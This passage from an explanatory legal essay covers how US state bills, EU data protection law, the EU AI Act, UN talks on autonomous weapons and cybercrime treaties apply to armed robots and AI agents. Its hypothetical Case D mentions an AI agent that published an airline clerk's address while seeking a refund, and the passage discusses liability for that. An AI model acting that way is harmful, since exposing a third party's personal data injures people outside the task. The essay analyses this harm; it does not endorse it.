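None of the state bills would do much to restrict federal agencies. The Massachusetts bill would exempt the Department of Defense but not the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. An ICE agent who armed a robot dog in Boston would therefore commit a crime under the bill, but the US Constitution generally protects federal officers from state prosecution for acts that federal law authorises and that they reasonably consider necessary to their duties. A state can forbid its own police to arm robots, but only Congress or ICE itself can reliably stop ICE agents from doing so.

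## What do European and international rules prohibit?

American bans on armed robots apply to a machine with a weapon on it. The European Union has no such ban, but it restricts decisions that computers make about people. Those restrictions probably forbid many autonomous weapons that their drafters did not consider. Governments have also discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a treaty that applies only to armed conflict. In November 2026 they agreed to spend two more years developing rules, without deciding whether the rules will be binding.

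### Is firing a weapon an automated decision?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The usual example is software that rejects a loan application. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it with safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented.

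Police come under a separate law, the Law Enforcement Directive. Its Article 11 requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that significantly affect a person, unless a law authorises them and gives the person at least a right to human intervention.

No court seems to have decided whether a machine that fires at somebody has made an automated decision under EU data protection law. Being shot or sprayed clearly affects a person more than being refused a loan, so the argument would be about the words "decision" and "processing". In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice read "decision" broadly in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency had only calculated a score, and a bank had then refused the loan. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. By the same reasoning, a classification that releases pepper spray would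 probably be one too.

The word "processing" is harder to apply, because both laws cover only personal data, meaning information about an identifiable person. A photograph of a man's face counts even if nobody knows his name yet. A tripwire or simple heat sensor detects only that something has moved. EU data law may therefore forbid a sentry that uses a camera to detect people before spraying them, but not one triggered by a wire or heat. Only the law on traps and assault would restrict the simpler device.

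The GDPR also exempts purely personal or household activities. In 2014 the Court of Justice refused this exemption to František Ryneš, a Czech man whose home security camera also filmed the public footpath. In Case B, the householder's sentry might fall outside the GDPR if its camera covered only his back garden, but not if it also covered the pavement. A company with a guard robot in its warehouse has no such exemption, and it can't rely on contract or consent to justify processing a burglar's data.

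The SCHUFA ruling also matters for supervised weapons. European data regulators do not accept a token human check and require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the outcome. If a guard has five seconds to answer and always presses "yes", a court could find that she drew so strongly on the machine's classification that the decision was automated.

A member state could try to pass a law authorising an autonomous police robot, since Article 11 allows for that if the law includes a right to human intervention. A review after a shooting could not undo the injury, so this right would protect people only if somebody could step in before the robot fired, which would make the robot a supervised weapon. A government could reply that a review afterwards satisfies the wording, but its law would still have to meet the human rights rules on police force.

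In Case D, the airline clerk whose address the agent published may do better under the GDPR, which allows claims for distress, than under the EU's product liability rules, which do not compensate distress without an illness. But he would have to identify and sue the "controller", the person or company that determined why and how the agent used his data. The refund customer will answer that she decided nothing about his address, and the developer that it didn't know he existed. A controller also escapes liability if it proves that it was in no way responsible.

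Britain kept the European rules on automated decisions when it left the EU, then relaxed them in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The act lets organisations automate most significant decisions if they inform the person affected, let them contest the decision and give them access to a human. Stricter conditions remain for sensitive data such as health records. The act treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it, which writes into law part of what campaigners against autonomous weapons demand. But the rights it gives people mostly apply after the decision, so it protects them much better against a wrongful loan refusal than against physical harm, such as being pepper-sprayed.

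### What the AI Act bans, and when

The EU's AI Act (2024) regulates AI systems according to their risk and has banned some uses outright since 2 February 2025. None of the original bans mentions weapons, but two would restrict an armed police robot.

One rule prohibits predicting that a person will commit a crime solely from a profile or personality traits. A robot could not treat a man as dangerous just because of his nationality or where he lives. Another rule allows police to scan faces in public places in real time only to find victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find people suspected of serious crimes. Even then, nobody may make a decision that has adverse legal effects on a person based solely on the system's output. If a robot recognised a wanted murderer at a railway station, it could alert officers, but the match alone could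 not justify shooting him.

The Act allows "high-risk" systems on conditions that include testing, record-keeping and human oversight. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, avoid trusting it automatically and stop it. High-risk uses in policing include lie detectors and software that evaluates evidence or assesses the risk that someone will offend.

Armed robots are not on the list. A robot that judged from a person's behaviour whether they were about to attack might count as assessing the risk that they would offend. A robot that fired whenever it saw a pistol might not count, because it would be recognising an object. Yet it would be far more dangerous than a lie detector, which is on the list. The European Commission can add uses to the list, and armed robots would be an obvious addition.

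The duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, published in the National Law Review in July, reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The December 2027 date applies to the police uses on the list. A police force that bought a listed system today would therefore have more than a year before the Act's oversight rules applied, though Article 11 would apply at once.

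The Act does not cover AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, even if a private contractor uses it. If the army lends a robot to the police, the Act applies, because the robot is then used for law enforcement. Counter-terrorism is harder to classify, since a government could call the same siege either policing or national security. The Act also exempts householders who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it would place no duties on the owner in Case B.

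European aviation rules bar drones in the "open" category, which covers most hobby flying, from carrying dangerous goods or dropping anything in flight. A hobbyist therefore cannot legally fly a grenade, and probably cannot fly a canister of tear gas. The rules do not cover police flights and generally do not apply indoors, so they would not stop the school drone in Case C.

### A treaty about war

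The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that its protocols cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States amended the Convention in 2001 to cover civil wars, but the amendment expressly excludes riots and isolated acts of violence. The Convention therefore does not apply to a burglary, a school shooting or an ordinary police siege.

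The Convention's 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN* (2025), a news release on the treaty talks, India, Israel, Russia and the United States have repeatedly used this rule to stop negotiations on a binding instrument.

The talks have still produced a report. A group of government experts, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss the "elements" of a possible instrument, and adopted the report by consensus on 4 September 2026. In den Bosch described the result to a preparatory meeting that month, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

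The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from December 2025, defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A system remains within the definition even if an operator sets the target profile in advance, or if it is used to injure people or damage objects without killing anyone. Shortly before the final report, the chair explained that the test is what a system can do, whatever its designers intended, according to another automatic transcript from the United Nations. He distinguished between a category of targets from which the machine chooses and a specific group chosen by the people planning the attack. On that reasoning, a drone that pursued one gunman whom a teacher had marked on her screen might not count as autonomous.

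The warehouse robot fits this definition well, provided that a robot armed only with pepper spray counts as "lethal". The December draft's prohibitions would not help the burglar, though, because they all concern attacks in war. The draft bans autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or have effects that nobody can anticipate and limit as the law of armed conflict requires. It also forbids attacks on civilians. It has no rules on warnings, arrest or using the least force necessary.

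### The Red Cross and its opponents

The ICRC wants a binding treaty that goes further by banning unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and by restricting the rest to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and missiles. In August 2026 the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) criticised the latest draft for not banning weapons that target people and for dropping the restriction to military objects.

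The ICRC proposed banning, "in all circumstances", systems triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of a person. This wording is close to the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, and would also describe a spring gun and the home sentry. The experts do not seem to have accepted the proposal. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute, and Panama regretted that the report left out critical protections for victims.

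Russia told the same meeting that the law of armed conflict already applies in full to weapons that use AI. It saw no convincing argument for new prohibitions, thought each state should decide for itself what form human control takes, and said autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. The American delegation was less dismissive and praised the agreed definition. It wanted several more years to work out how existing rules apply, with smaller groups of legal and technical experts and voluntary exchanges about what each state does. The Straits Times' *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that both countries have opposed new binding instruments, arguing that existing law is sufficient.

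This objection has some force in war, where using a weapon that cannot tell soldiers from civilians is already illegal. A new treaty would mostly repeat that rule unless it also banned targeting people. But "existing law" in Geneva means the law of armed conflict, which does not govern police weapons, so the objection gives no reason to leave them unregulated.

Opponents of a treaty hold different positions. Türkiye said that the experts' work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. India warned against stigmatising new technology and stressed that countries face different security conditions. China asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate.

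### What happened in November 2026

Countries opposed to a treaty cannot block a General Assembly vote, which needs only a majority. The table shows the votes on three non-binding resolutions on autonomous weapons.

| Date | Body | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | General Assembly | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| December 2025 | General Assembly | 164 | 6 | 7 |
| October 2026 | First Committee | 163 | 5 | not reported |

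Every member state has a vote in the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, whose resolution called for negotiations. In 2024 the opponents were Russia, Belarus and North Korea. The United States and Israel had joined them by October 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). The 2025 figures come from the General Assembly's record, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025).

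The 163 votes overstate support for a ban, because a state could vote for talks and still want a weak or non-binding result. Human Rights Watch counted more than 120 countries in favour of a treaty in May 2025. In August 2026, over 70 states were ready to start negotiating from the experts' text, according to the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026). A year earlier, 42 states had made a similar joint statement (Stop Killer Robots, 2025).

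The Seventh Review Conference of the CCW opened on 16 November and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening negotiations, but the conference agreed only to further talks. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes this weaker result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia. Africanews' *Nations agree to further talks on regulating AI 'killer robots and drones'* (2026) also names Israel as an opponent.

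Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that some delegations refused to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference agreed to "develop" one as a compromise. CNA reports the agreed word as "elaborate". The experts now have two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity. Both reactions are fair. The previous mandate was for elements of an instrument, and the new one is for the instrument itself. But any country that refuses a binding treaty will still be able to block one in 2028, as it could in 2026.

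### What would a treaty change for the police?

Before the conference, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, opposed lethal and less-lethal autonomous weapons in policing. He argued that machines cannot assess whether force is necessary or whether milder means would be enough (News' *UN rights chief urges binding treaty on autonomous weapons before too late* (2026)). Human Rights Watch's *‘Killer Robots’ Threaten Human Rights During War, Peace* (2025) predicts that these weapons will spread to law enforcement and border control, and gives this as a reason for a treaty.

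| Text or proposal | Weapons that target people | Police use |
|---|---|---|
| Experts' draft, summer 2026 | No general ban | No rules |
| ICRC | Ban | Covered only if the treaty applies outside war |
| Amnesty International | Ban | Covered, including less-lethal weapons |
| Human Rights Watch | Ban | Covered |
| Volker Türk | Ban | Covered, including less-lethal weapons |

Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), issued jointly with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called in Geneva for a new protocol to the CCW. Unless its drafters wrote otherwise, such a protocol would apply only in armed conflict and place no new limits on the police. A protocol covering policing is legally possible, because the 2001 amendment lets later protocols set a different scope, but it would need the consent of the same governments that would not accept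 the word "negotiate".

A treaty's wording can determine whether it restricts police and civilians as well as soldiers. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids soldiers to use tear gas as a method of warfare but lets police use it on crowds. If states banned autonomous weapons only in war, manufacturers could still sell them to police forces. By contrast, members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use anti-personnel mines "under any circumstances", and they must make violations a crime for everyone under their jurisdiction, including police and private citizens.

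Governments negotiated the Mine Ban Treaty outside the CCW after consensus there had produced only weak limits on mines. They could do the same for autonomous weapons, either in the General Assembly or at a separate conference. The Assembly's first meeting on the subject, in May 2025, discussed policing as well as war. The main producers would probably not join such a treaty. The United States, Russia and China never joined the mine treaty, and some European members have recently left it because they feel threatened by Russia. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them out of the CCW, and Russia called other forums counterproductive.

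If a treaty with the ICRC's wording did apply to police and private owners, it would ban the home sentry in Case B and a warehouse robot that sprays whoever fits its profile. It would probably also ban a robot that fires unless a guard presses "no", because a person's presence still triggers it. The police robot in Case A and the school drone in Case C would remain legal, since a human decides to fire each time. A state that joined would have to enforce the rules against its own residents. However, most of the known armed civilian robots are American, and American police would be unaffected unless the United States joined.

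### Criminals, armed groups and software

Türk and the ICRC also worry that autonomous weapons will spread to criminals and armed groups. The ICRC notes that people outside armies have acquired, modified and misused other weapons. It is unclear whether autonomous weapons have already attacked people. The Straits Times reported in August 2026 that armies were not known to have used them against human targets. In November, according to Africanews, activists said that armed drones that can strike targets independently were already in a few conflict zones, but not widely used.

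A treaty on autonomous weapons would do little about the drones that criminals such as the Mexican cartels already arm, because murder is illegal with or without one. A ban could still help by keeping finished weapons out of army stores, from which criminals might steal or buy them. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers is a useful precedent because it forbids states to transfer those weapons to any state or "non-State entity". A similar clause for autonomous weapons would make it illegal to supply them to a militia, even in peacetime.

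Software that recognises people and aims at them is harder to contain than hardware such as mines, because it can be copied at no cost and does not have to be physically carried across a border. The experts' December draft defines an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technological components that work together, so neither a targeting program nor an ordinary rifle would meet the definition on its own. A hobbyist who downloaded the program and bought the rifle would have an autonomous weapon only when he connected them. He would probably do this at home, where national criminal law is much more likely than a treaty to apply to him.

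The international agreements relevant to software agents that hack or harass people are about cybercrime. The Geneva talks do not cover such agents. The Council of Europe's Budapest Convention of 2001 and a UN convention that the General Assembly adopted in December 2024 both require their members to make intentional unauthorised access to computers a crime. They therefore cover a person who sends an agent to break into an airline's computers, but not the customer in Case D, who only asked for a refund.
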